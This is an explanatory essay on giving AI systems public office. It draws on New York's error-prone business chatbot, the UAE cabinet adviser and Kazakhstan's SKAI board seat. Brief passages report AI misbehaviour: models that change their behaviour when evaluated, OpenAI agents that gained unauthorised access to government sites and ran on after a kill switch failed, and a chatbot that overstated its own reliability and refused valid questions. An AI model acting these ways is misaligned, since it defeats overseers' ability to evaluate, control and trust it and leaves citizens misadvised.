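# Whether conversational AI systems should hold government or elected office

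## The roles an AI system could be given, and what trusting it with one means

A conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that can discuss almost any subject in ordinary language. Over the past few years, governments have started to give these systems public roles. Some answer residents' questions about permits or business rules. Others occupy posts that only people held before. Albania has named one a minister, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has given one a vote on its board. A few candidates have asked voters to elect an AI system. Whether this is wise depends on the role and on what a person would have to believe about the system to trust it there.

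### How a model becomes an "official"

Every such system is built on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. The developer, meaning the company or body that trains the model, sets those numbers in two broad stages. It first adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. It then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of what looks like the system's character, such as its caution or its even tone on contested subjects, comes from the developer's choices in this second stage.

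The operator is the agency, party or person that configures the model for a role and runs it. Operators write a system prompt and seldom retrain the model. The prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually do not see. It might give the system a name and a title, confine it to procurement law, and forbid it to discuss the opposition. The operator can also attach statutes, minutes and budgets, and the amount of text is now rarely an obstacle. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' own specifications, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as able to handle one million tokens (word fragments) at a time, or several hundred thousand English words.

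When a citizen or a minister types a question, the model answers by computing a continuation of the prompt, the documents and the question. If the operator has connected the system to other software, the output can also trigger actions, such as recording a vote or releasing a payment.

Taking office does not change the model itself, which could be a maths tutor or an adviser to the rival party if given a different prompt. According to TecAdmin, nobody can download Fable 5.2 or the other large models released that month, so a government using one would depend on outside servers. Anthropic commits to keeping Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027, about three years before a four-year term beginning today would end, so the operator might have to put a different model into the office partway through.

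### The ladder of roles

The roles run from giving information to holding a mandate from voters.

| Role | What the system's output does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser to citizens | Informs a resident, who then acts | New York City's chatbot for business owners |
| Adviser to officials | Informs or recommends; a human decides | The United Arab Emirates' AI adviser to its cabinet |
| Voting member of a body | Counts as one vote among several | SKAI, on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund |
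| Minister | Takes effect as a government decision, at least on paper | Diella, Albania's AI minister |
| Elected representative | Decides with a mandate from voters | The chatbot that a candidate in Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to obey |

Unlike both kinds of adviser, the board member and the minister make decisions, if their titles mean what they appear to mean. In an elected role, the system would usually need a human proxy who legally holds the office or candidacy and promises to follow the system's output.

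Courts distinguished between advising and deciding before chatbots existed. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from treating the score as the determining factor in a sentence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites the ruling as a case where ordinary institutions constrained an algorithm. COMPAS was easier to constrain because it was simple and about as accurate as untrained volunteers.

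### Why anyone would want this

There is a serious case for giving AI systems more senior government roles. A minister may have to decide on fishing quotas and pension rules on the same day without knowing either subject well, while a single model has been trained on a good deal of material about both. It is available at any hour, in dozens of languages, to people who could never get a meeting with an official. It can apply the same instructions to the ten-thousandth application as to the first, unaffected by mood. It also has no relatives who need contracts and no bank account to receive bribes, which matters a great deal where procurement is corrupt.

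AI systems should also be compared with actual officials, who discriminate, tire and make mistakes. People seem to notice these faults once they have thought about AI. *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* (University of Exeter, 2026) describes a survey experiment on discrimination in public-sector hiring. The researchers randomly varied whether respondents rated AI or human recruiters first, and thinking about AI first made people judge the human recruiters more harshly. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether AI or human recruiters discriminate less.

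Two of these advantages are weaker than they look. A system that treats everyone consistently will also repeat the same mistake in every case, whereas a hundred clerks would make different mistakes. And although the model has no family or money to protect, the people who write its system prompt do, and they could write it to serve their own interests.

### Four tests

Trusting a system with a public role means believing that it is competent, that someone is accountable for what it does, that it has the right to decide, and that it serves the people it ought to serve. For human officials, appointment, oath, salary and law link these four beliefs, so we seldom consider them separately, but for an AI system each one needs its own evidence.

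**Competence** is what has changed most in these systems, and impressions from 2023 or 2024 are out of date. According to Hindustan Times (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and produced a working operating system that boots on a laptop. That is the company's own account, but independent rankings also put the model at or near the top. Those rankings don't measure the ability to govern. Artificial Analysis (2026), whose index is among the most cited, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general questions, with no component for governing. GDPx, the benchmark used by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, deliberately excludes government on the grounds that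 frontier models will matter more elsewhere. AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, may be the closest to a government department's routine work, and the best score among the new models was 53.9%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's view of one model, but the trait he describes would be a bad one in a public servant.

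### Who answers for it

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's article about the European Union, defines accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Scholars now apply this definition to AI. Bovens divides the process into information, debate and judgement. First, the official reports what they did and why. Then a particular forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, asks questions and challenges the answers. Finally, the forum approves or condemns the conduct, and the official may face consequences. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing documents does not oblige anyone to face questions. One of Bovens's examples is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to answer to a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism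 and corruption. Her career and public image collapsed during the process.

An AI system can go through part of this process. Its operator can log every input and output, and it can answer any number of questions from a committee. But an explanation it generates afterwards is new text and need not describe the computation that produced the decision. Imposing consequences on it is harder still. Bovens counts blocking or amending a decision as a consequence, and a parliament could do that to a machine's decision as easily as to a minister's. But the prospect of consequences also makes officials careful before they decide, whereas an AI system has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose, and switching it off is closer to a repair than to a punishment.

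So the forum has to reach the people behind the system, which can work. Rost rated several existing arrangements for governing AI against Bovens's three conditions. American regulation of AI medical devices was rated "strong" because manufacturers must report, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the regulator can order a recall. Sentencing software was rated "strained" because trade secrecy blocked access to information and no forum could make the developer justify its errors. These are one analyst's ratings, and most of the medical devices are narrow tools that reviewers can still assess. General-purpose models are harder to inspect. Rost points out that recent ones detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Even full access to such a model may therefore not show a parliament how it behaves in office.

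When a machine's choice causes harm and nobody behind the machine can fairly be held responsible either, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Matthias (2004) made the original argument in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that we hold makers and operators responsible for a machine because we assume they can predict what it will do, but that with machines that learn, they cannot, even in principle. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with the gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a split since then between "fatalists", who think the gap is permanent, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb it.

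The deflationists have a good reply for public office. A government that knowingly appoints a system it cannot predict can answer for the appointment, even if nobody foresaw the particular mistake. The more likely problem is what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) call the "public accountability gap", one of four they identify in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. It can arise even with a predictable system, when discretion moves from civil servants to IT experts and data analysts, often at private companies. The public can hardly scrutinise their work, so citizens cannot hold the people who made a decision to account.

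### The right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for others. It differs from acceptance, since people may put up with a ruler who has no right to rule or resent one who does. Political scientists usually judge legitimacy by three criteria. Fritz Scharpf named two of them, input and output, and *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput. Input legitimacy depends on who authorised the decision, chiefly through elections and representation. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process was open, efficient and accountable, and whether officials consulted those affected. Output legitimacy depends on how well the result works for the public.

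Supporters of AI officials appeal to the results such systems could deliver, and there is precedent for this. Voters elect neither the European Central Bank nor the European Court of Justice, and Schmidt notes that scholars have mostly tied the legitimacy of both to their performance. The lack of an election therefore cannot be a decisive objection to an AI system on a board. But people run those institutions, under rules that assume officials are human. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe in *The Digital Gorilla* that administrative law's standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review all remain tied to human officials. A court reviewing an AI minister's ruling would first have to decide whose reasons it was reviewing.

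An elected government can give an AI system some authority by appointing it, and voters could in principle give it more by electing it. But it is unclear what they would be voting for, since the operator can rewrite the system's prompt the day after the election and the developer can retire the model. Some theorists go further and argue that certain decisions belong to humans, no matter how capable the machine or how fair the procedure.

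Surveys measure only acceptance, but it tends to fall as AI is given more authority. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people saw decisions as more legitimate when AI supported a human official than when it replaced one, and consistently rejected fully autonomous decisions. In another survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), some respondents read about how difficult it is to hold AI accountable for wrong decisions. They then agreed less that they could effectively challenge a decision of the state, partly because the text had just told them so. Their trust also fell, which is more informative because the text had not directly told them to expect it.

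### Whom it serves

Even a competent, lawful and answerable system needs someone to choose its goal. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) remark in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science determines what a society should optimise for. The developer shapes the goal through training, the operator through the system prompt, and the user only through the question. These parties can want different things. For example, a resident who asks a government's chatbot whether to appeal against a government decision is seeking advice against the government from a system the government operates.

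Most governments would also be renting the system from an outside developer. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarises an expert panel's finding that a small number of American and Chinese actors dominate development of the most advanced models, and that the public has had little say in it. Systems also sometimes do things nobody authorised. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, records OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. In a separate incident on 20 September, an automated kill switch failed, and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. None of these agents held a public post, but the incidents show that an operator's instructions do not reliably predict what a strong system will do.

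### Why fluent talk is weak evidence

A person's fluent answer about drainage law is some evidence that they have dealt with it, because that kind of fluency is hard to fake. A language model writes equally fluently about nearly everything. An observation E supports a hypothesis H only to the extent that the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H) exceeds 1. Let E be a courteous, well-argued reply, and let H be the claim that the system serves the citizen who asked. A system prompted to favour the ruling party would also give such a reply, so the ratio is close to 1 and the citizen learns almost nothing from the reply about whether the system serves them.

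Fluency also does not make a system accountable or legitimate. The system can generate a well-worded apology, but this does not create a forum with power over anyone, and good arguments cannot replace a statute or an election. Fluency is some evidence of competence, though weaker than it seems. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent work in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

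Even an advisory role is only as safe as the human check on it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence that the bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength varies by task, interface and accountability. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice more credible, and that people skip independent checks most when they are under mental load. If a busy office approves whatever the system recommends, the system is making the decisions even if its role is officially advisory.

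Automation bias isn't inevitable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) found no automation bias in three experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Those civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. The advice in these experiments also came from algorithms that predate today's conversational systems.

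Design can help too. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less blindly on a recommendation if they must commit to their own answer before seeing it. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it. A cabinet that consults an AI system on pension reform because none of its members can work the problem through is poorly placed to form its own answer first or to check the system's explanation.

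## New York City's business chatbot and the gap between fluent and correct advice

Like that cabinet, a shop owner who asks a government chatbot about employment law is badly placed to check the answer, because an owner who knew the law would not need to ask. New York City offered owners such a chatbot from autumn 2023 until early 2026. It only gave advice, but owners who followed that advice could have broken the law.

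### From launch to shutdown

The chatbot was part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together on one website, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. When Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023, the city promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

Journalists tested the chatbot five months later, and The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported wrong answers on housing, tips and cash payments. The Markup reported that ten staff members separately asked whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers and all got the same wrong answer, although one reporter had earlier got the right one. A few days later, the Associated Press published Offenhartz's *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (2024), which reported that the chatbot had also said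 an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten.

Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that new technology improves through use. The city strengthened the notice on the page, telling users to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes, as the outlet's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports.

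That October, a city council member asked Alex Foard, of the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, whether the chatbot's answers were now accurate. Foard replied that better models had reduced the errors, but he had no figures and could not describe the testing done before launch (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). In Bovens's terms, the council had a forum and an official to question but very little information.

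According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), the technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The office had divided by the number of prompts recorded rather than the number of questions asked. Measured by questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Of the 70 users who rated an answer that July or August, 50 gave it a thumbs down, though people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating.

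By then the chatbot's faults had partly changed. It often declined questions it should have answered, such as those about rubbish collection or business licences, replying that it only covered New York City government topics. When the auditors repeated a question about business rubbish, they got a detailed answer. The chatbot also failed to answer a question about summer camps when the wording was "kid 5 year old" instead of "5 year old kid", a serious fault in a city where many residents speak English as a second language. After the 2024 reports, the city had apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take, which reduces false answers but also turns away people with valid questions.

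Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and within weeks called the chatbot "functionally unusable". He put its cost at around half a million dollars, a tiny part of the $12 billion budget gap he was discussing. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000, though The Markup could not establish what it cost to maintain. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the first reports of the chatbot giving illegal advice and suggested cutting it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after those reports.

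His administration has since proposed a rule for companies' customer service chatbots that MyCity would have struggled to meet. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) describes the rule, proposed in October, which would make companies offer customers a human and stop their chatbots from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

### Three answers and the actual rules

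The voucher question concerned tenants who pay part of their rent with public assistance, such as the federal Section 8 programme. The chatbot answered that landlords need not accept these tenants. The New York City Commission on Human Rights' *Source of Income Discrimination* (2023) gives only two exceptions to the duty to accept them: an unadvertised flat in a building that houses at most two families, including the landlord's own, and a room in a home where the landlord or a relative lives. Neither exception applies if the unit itself receives public assistance. The city can impose penalties of up to $250,000 per wilful violation.

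The chatbot said that a restaurant could go cash-free and that no city regulation prevented it. The city has required shops and restaurants to accept cash since November 2020, with limited exceptions. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000, and each later one up to $1,500.

The chatbot also told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Under state law, no employer may "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" an employee receives (New York State Senate, *Section 196-D Gratuities*). Employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage they owe, but the workers still keep the money.

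### Where confident errors come from

A language model produces right and wrong answers in the same way, by picking one likely fragment of text after another, and nothing in that procedure checks whether the answer is true. The model's probabilities contain some information about how reliable the answer is, but the user normally sees only the words, and training on highly rated answers tends to favour a confident tone. Because the software usually picks with some randomness, the same question can also get opposite answers at different times, which would explain the conflicting answers The Markup received about vouchers.

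Two of the chatbot's errors probably also came from its training data. Federal law does not generally require private landlords to accept vouchers or shops to accept cash, so much accurate American writing on both subjects is wrong for New York City. A model trained on that writing will tend to repeat the national rule unless something in the prompt overrides it.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. The operator splits official documents into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in wording or meaning and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. This gives the model local rules that were rare in its training text, and lets the operator update those rules without retraining the model and link to sources. MyCity appears to have worked roughly this way, since New York described it as using the city's published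 business information.

But even with retrieval, the model still has to draw the conclusion. Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes the chatbot's full answer about tips. The answer began with a correct account of a city page on how employees and employers must report tips, then used "therefore" to conclude that the employer could take a portion. The page was genuine and accurate, but it didn't address who owns tips, so citing it only made the false conclusion look better supported.

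The search can also miss the right page, in which case the model falls back on what it learned in training, or the page it finds may be out of date. In May 2026, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Guidance for Food Stores and Retail Establishments* (2026) changed the city's reading of the cash rule. Earlier interpretations may have exempted some payments through phone apps. Under the new guidance, a coffee shop breaks the law if customers on its premises can pay only through its app. A chatbot that retrieved the older guidance and summarised it accurately would give illegal advice.

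Los Angeles was more cautious. Its chief information officer told the Associated Press in 2024 that the city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models to run them. Such chatbots usually handle fewer questions, but staff can check their answers before the public sees them.

### Who bears the loss

An error on a government website does more damage than the same error on a stranger's blog, because readers have good reason to believe it. MyCity's page described the chatbot as trained to provide "official NYC Business information". The city writes many of the rules, enforces them and publishes the guidance, so a business owner who trusted its chatbot was being sensible. Under the disclaimer, owners were supposed to check every answer against the city's website, which removes most of the reason for having a chatbot. According to The Markup, the answers often came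 without the links users needed for this.

Companies have had to pay for this kind of mistake. Offenhartz notes that Air Canada had to refund a customer after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. Kevin Kim, then the city's commissioner for small business, alluded to that case at a panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government." He meant that the city could not risk losing the public's trust, but governments may also be less likely than companies to be held liable for such mistakes.

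American courts have long been reluctant to hold governments to their officials' mistakes. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a local agent of a federal insurer had assured farmers that their reseeded wheat qualified for coverage. The regulations excluded it, and after a drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court refused to make the insurer pay. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city enforce a height limit against a developer who had built under a permit the city had issued by mistake. The rule has narrow exceptions, but a business owner with only a chat transcript would seem to have a weaker claim than the developer, because a permit is a formal act by the city and the chatbot's page warned against relying on it.

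Bad advice might still help an owner argue for leniency. A landlord who refused a voucher on the city chatbot's advice could say that the violation was not wilful, but that would not help the tenant who lost the flat. Many of MyCity's worst answers put someone other than the user at risk, such as a tenant, a waiter or a worker who had reported harassment. These people never saw the disclaimer and could not check the advice.

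### How accurate current systems are

The models behind the 2024 answers are long obsolete. The most useful recent test is by Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026). In *CIVI*, they gave ten models a web search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. Another model wrote the questions from 576 official web pages, and two people with experience of public-sector AI checked each question. Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scored only if it selected all the correct options and no others.

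Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 78.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 63.1%, and the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 45.5%. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions, on which Gemini scored 77.3%.

Local questions were the hardest, which is consistent with New York's experience. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on municipal ones, although GPT-5.4 did slightly better on municipal questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that training data contains too little local material. After examining the models' searches and testing the models with the right page supplied, they attributed 72.1% of the failures to retrieval problems. Models that searched more often did not always score higher. DeepSeek V3.2 searched on 99.8% of questions and scored 51.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% and scored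 62.4%.

These scores probably exaggerate how often an ordinary answer would mislead someone, because the wrong options were designed to be tempting and a partly correct selection counted as a failure. All ten models used the same outside search service, with a limit of ten pages per question, so a city with a well-organised index of its own documents might do better. Newer models might also do better, as the test did not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. But the models tested were far stronger than those of 2024, and local rules and retrieval still caused errors.

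A good public adviser has to answer when it has the right rule and decline when it does not, and an overall accuracy score can hide failures of both kinds. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 22,066 questions and answers built from the British government's website. It found that the models rarely declined to answer, wrote at length and varied enough in accuracy to undermine their usefulness. MyCity, by contrast, declined too readily in 2025.

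### What a 2% error rate means

A city chatbot that gives 500,000 answers a year and gets 2% of them wrong would give 10,000 wrong answers a year. The assumed error rate is much lower than any that Liu and colleagues or the New York auditors measured. The volume is plausible for a large service, since chatbots at three American federal agencies have together handled over 70 million interactions. MyCity was far smaller, receiving about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or roughly 13,000 a year at that pace. If the auditors' figures for August held all year, between about 960 and 2,000 of those 13,000 questions would not have received an accurate answer.

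Ten thousand wrong answers might be an improvement if people would otherwise call a help desk whose staff made more mistakes. As a rough comparison, the five people in the CIVI test got 7.3% of the questions wrong, which would come to about 37,000 errors over 500,000 answers. Gemini's error rate on the same questions would produce about 113,000. But these people were searching for themselves, with no training in the subject and no caller waiting, so a real help desk's results may differ a good deal. Its staff can also ask what kind of building the caller owns before answering, or pass the call to a specialist. However, a help desk closes at night and keeps people on hold, and some of them will give up and guess.

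The cost of the errors matters as well as their number. If one in twenty of the 10,000 wrong answers led to a $1,000 fine, business owners would lose $500,000 a year, about what Mamdani said the chatbot cost the city. That loss would not appear in the chatbot's budget, and the city would collect the fines. A city could take on the loss itself by promising not to fine anyone who can show they followed its chatbot's answer. It would then have a financial reason to measure the error rate honestly, though tenants and workers harmed by the advice would still need a separate remedy.

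## Seats on government boards in the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan

Unlike New York's chatbot, which advised people who have to follow the rules, the AI systems in the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan sit on boards that make the rules, where one piece of bad advice can affect a whole country. The Emirati system may only advise, while Kazakhstan's also has a vote. But a single vote rarely changes the outcome on a board that nearly always agrees, so both systems probably have most of their influence through what the other members read or hear from them before deciding.

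### The adviser to the Emirati cabinet

On 20 June 2025, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, it would also join the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It was meant to support decisions, analyse them in real time, give technical advice and make policies more efficient.

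The announcement did not include the name of the model or its developer. It also left unclear whether ministers would see the advice before or during meetings, and whether anyone would keep a record. The government has disclosed little since. There appears to be no published example of a recommendation the system made, or of one that ministers rejected, so its influence could be negligible, considerable or somewhere in between.

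In April 2026, the government announced a plan to move half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The sheikh described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The plan, described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, does not mention the cabinet's AI adviser. But it affects the ministers who receive the advice, because the government will assess them partly on how quickly they adopt AI. A minister who often overrules the adviser could therefore look slow to adapt, even if each of those decisions was right.

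Ministers also have practical reasons to rely on such a system. At the meeting that launched the plan, the cabinet also approved a postal addressing system, a policy on sharing government data, a plan for ivory and rhinoceros conservation, and 16 international agreements. Ministers may have had time to read only a short summary of some of these items.

### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is wholly owned by the government and holds state companies in oil, gas, electricity and telecoms. SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, joined the fund's board on 26 September 2025, and the fund presented it to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev the following week. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) described it as an independent digital board member with voting rights.

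SKAI uses AlemLLM, a Kazakh language model that belongs to the country's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. It analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and the fund's other historical papers. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies, and has no access to the open internet. This helps keep confidential papers safe, but it also means the fund probably wrote much of what SKAI can consult about the fund.

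Its first meeting, in October 2025, is the only detailed public example of its work. Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes SKAI briefing the board as an analyst might. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the fund would far exceed its target for the year.

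A careful analyst would also have questioned some of the figures. In the first nine months of 2024, the fund supposedly signed 414 contracts with 516 producers, fewer than one each. In the same months of 2025, it signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. The press office may have mistyped the earlier number, or the fund may have counted differently in the two years. Either way, the number of suppliers fell slightly while spending rose. A board trying to support domestic industry would want to know this, and the headline figure of 75% doesn't show it.

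According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings that followed its election. A general footnote attributes members' absences to "objective reasons". In January 2026, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said that each meeting has three to seven items, and that SKAI gives an opinion on every one and votes on the basis of that opinion. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes him as saying that SKAI, like the other members, had voted for practically all of the items.

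"Practically all" suggests that SKAI did something else at least once, and that vote would be the most informative. The fund does not appear to have published it, or any of SKAI's other individual votes or written opinions. Its annual report lists attendance and the subjects discussed, but not how each member voted. The votes should still be on record, because the Republic of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* requires the minutes of a board meeting held in person to record each member's vote on each item. The company keeps those minutes, and the secretary must show them to any board member who asks, but not to the public.

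SKAI has also lost the label "independent" since the launch. The fund's sustainability reporting, in a chapter titled Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, counts four independent directors among the eight members and does not include SKAI. That seems right, since the government owns both the fund and the model, and the prime minister chairs the board.

### A seat the law does not allow

SKAI's seat seems to be unlawful. When SKAI joined, Article 54 of the company law allowed only individuals to sit on a board and forbade them to transfer their functions to anyone else. QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment and published the reply. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported in January 2026 that the regulator had confirmed that only a natural person can be a director. The rule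 applies to every joint-stock company, whatever the state's stake. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility.

This had no visible effect. When a new director joined in spring 2026, the stock exchange KASE gave the board's size as "eight people" in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), which is correct only if SKAI is counted. The fund's own website still listed SKAI on its *Board of Directors* page in late August.

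Hardly anyone can take the matter to court. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful board decision that violates its rights or the company's, but the only shareholder here is the government. A director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can also challenge it, but directors who nearly always vote together will seldom have a reason to. Even if one sued, a court might let the decision stand because the human votes were enough to carry it.

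### When the eighth vote counts

In August 2026, the board had seven human members besides SKAI. Each member has one vote, and a motion normally needs a simple majority of those attending. If all eight attend, SKAI can turn a 4–3 split among the humans into a 4–4 tie, but with any wider split it can change only the margin.

Suppose the seven people vote independently, each by tossing a fair coin. There are 2⁷ = 128 equally likely outcomes. Exactly four people vote in favour in 35 of them, and three do in another 35, so a 4–3 split occurs in 70 of 128 cases, or about 55%.

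The effect of a forced tie depends on whether the chair has a casting vote, which the law allows a company's charter to grant but does not require. If the chair has none, a tied motion fails because it lacks a majority. SKAI can then change the result only by blocking a motion that four people support and three oppose, which happens in 35 of the 128 cases.

If the chair does have a casting vote, SKAI changes the result only when the chair is one of the three people in the minority and SKAI sides with them. This is possible in 30 of the 128 cases. The chair is the prime minister, so SKAI's vote could help him overrule a majority of the human directors but could never turn a win for him into a defeat.

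Real directors agree far more often than they would if they voted by coin flip. If each of the seven independently had a 95% chance of supporting an item, they would split 4–3 on only about 0.4% of items. The board considered 79 items in 2025, so at that rate a 4–3 split would occur once every three or four years. The directors' votes are not independent either, because they talk to one another and read the same papers.

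SKAI's vote could have mattered more in its first months. The board had six human members when SKAI joined, and a seventh, elected that December, attended none of his three meetings in 2025. Six people can split 3–3, and SKAI's vote would then have decided the matter. If each of the six voted by coin toss, this would happen in 20 of 64 cases, or about 31%. But if Ospanov's account is right, the board hardly ever divided.

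### Influence before the vote

An adviser can change a result without voting. Suppose three of the seven directors support selling a pipeline and four oppose it, but two of the opponents change their minds after reading SKAI's favourable opinion. The sale now has six votes, five from humans and one from SKAI. The minutes would show a comfortable majority even without SKAI's vote, although the sale would have failed without its opinion. A system with no vote, as in the UAE, would have had the same effect if it had given the same opinion.

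Samruk-Kazyna's board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 in absentee form, with members voting by ballot. Directors who vote from papers don't hear colleagues challenge a summary, so the summary matters more.

The fund is also extending SKAI beyond the boardroom. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes a plan to combine assistants for procurement, finance, investments, risk and other fields into a single SKAI assistant. Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда* quotes Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, predicting that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. If staff use SKAI to prepare a proposal and the board then asks SKAI for an opinion on it, the board may get the same opinion twice, and a mistake in the proposal could easily survive the review.

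SKAI's source material may also make it more likely to agree with the board. If it bases its opinions on 17 years of the board's decisions, it will tend to favour proposals that resemble those the board has already approved. Those records could help it detect when a proposal contradicts an old decision that everyone else has forgotten, but it is less likely to detect a mistake that the board has been making since 2008.

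The appointment has shown little sign so far of improving the fund's governance. On 1 December 2026, Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, replaced Zhakupov. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that Tokayev criticised the fund that day for bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards of directors. He also pointed out that 57% of its non-competitive procurement came from deals between companies within the group. These problems are much older than SKAI, which had one vote and little more than a year to make a difference. Even so, Tokayev was still asking for more transparency 14 months after the fund promised that SKAI would increase it.

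### Do officials follow the machine?

Governments can defend an AI adviser by pointing out that humans still make the decision. That defense works only if those humans check the advice. The experiments with officials are fairly reassuring about whether they do, but none of them resembles a cabinet meeting.

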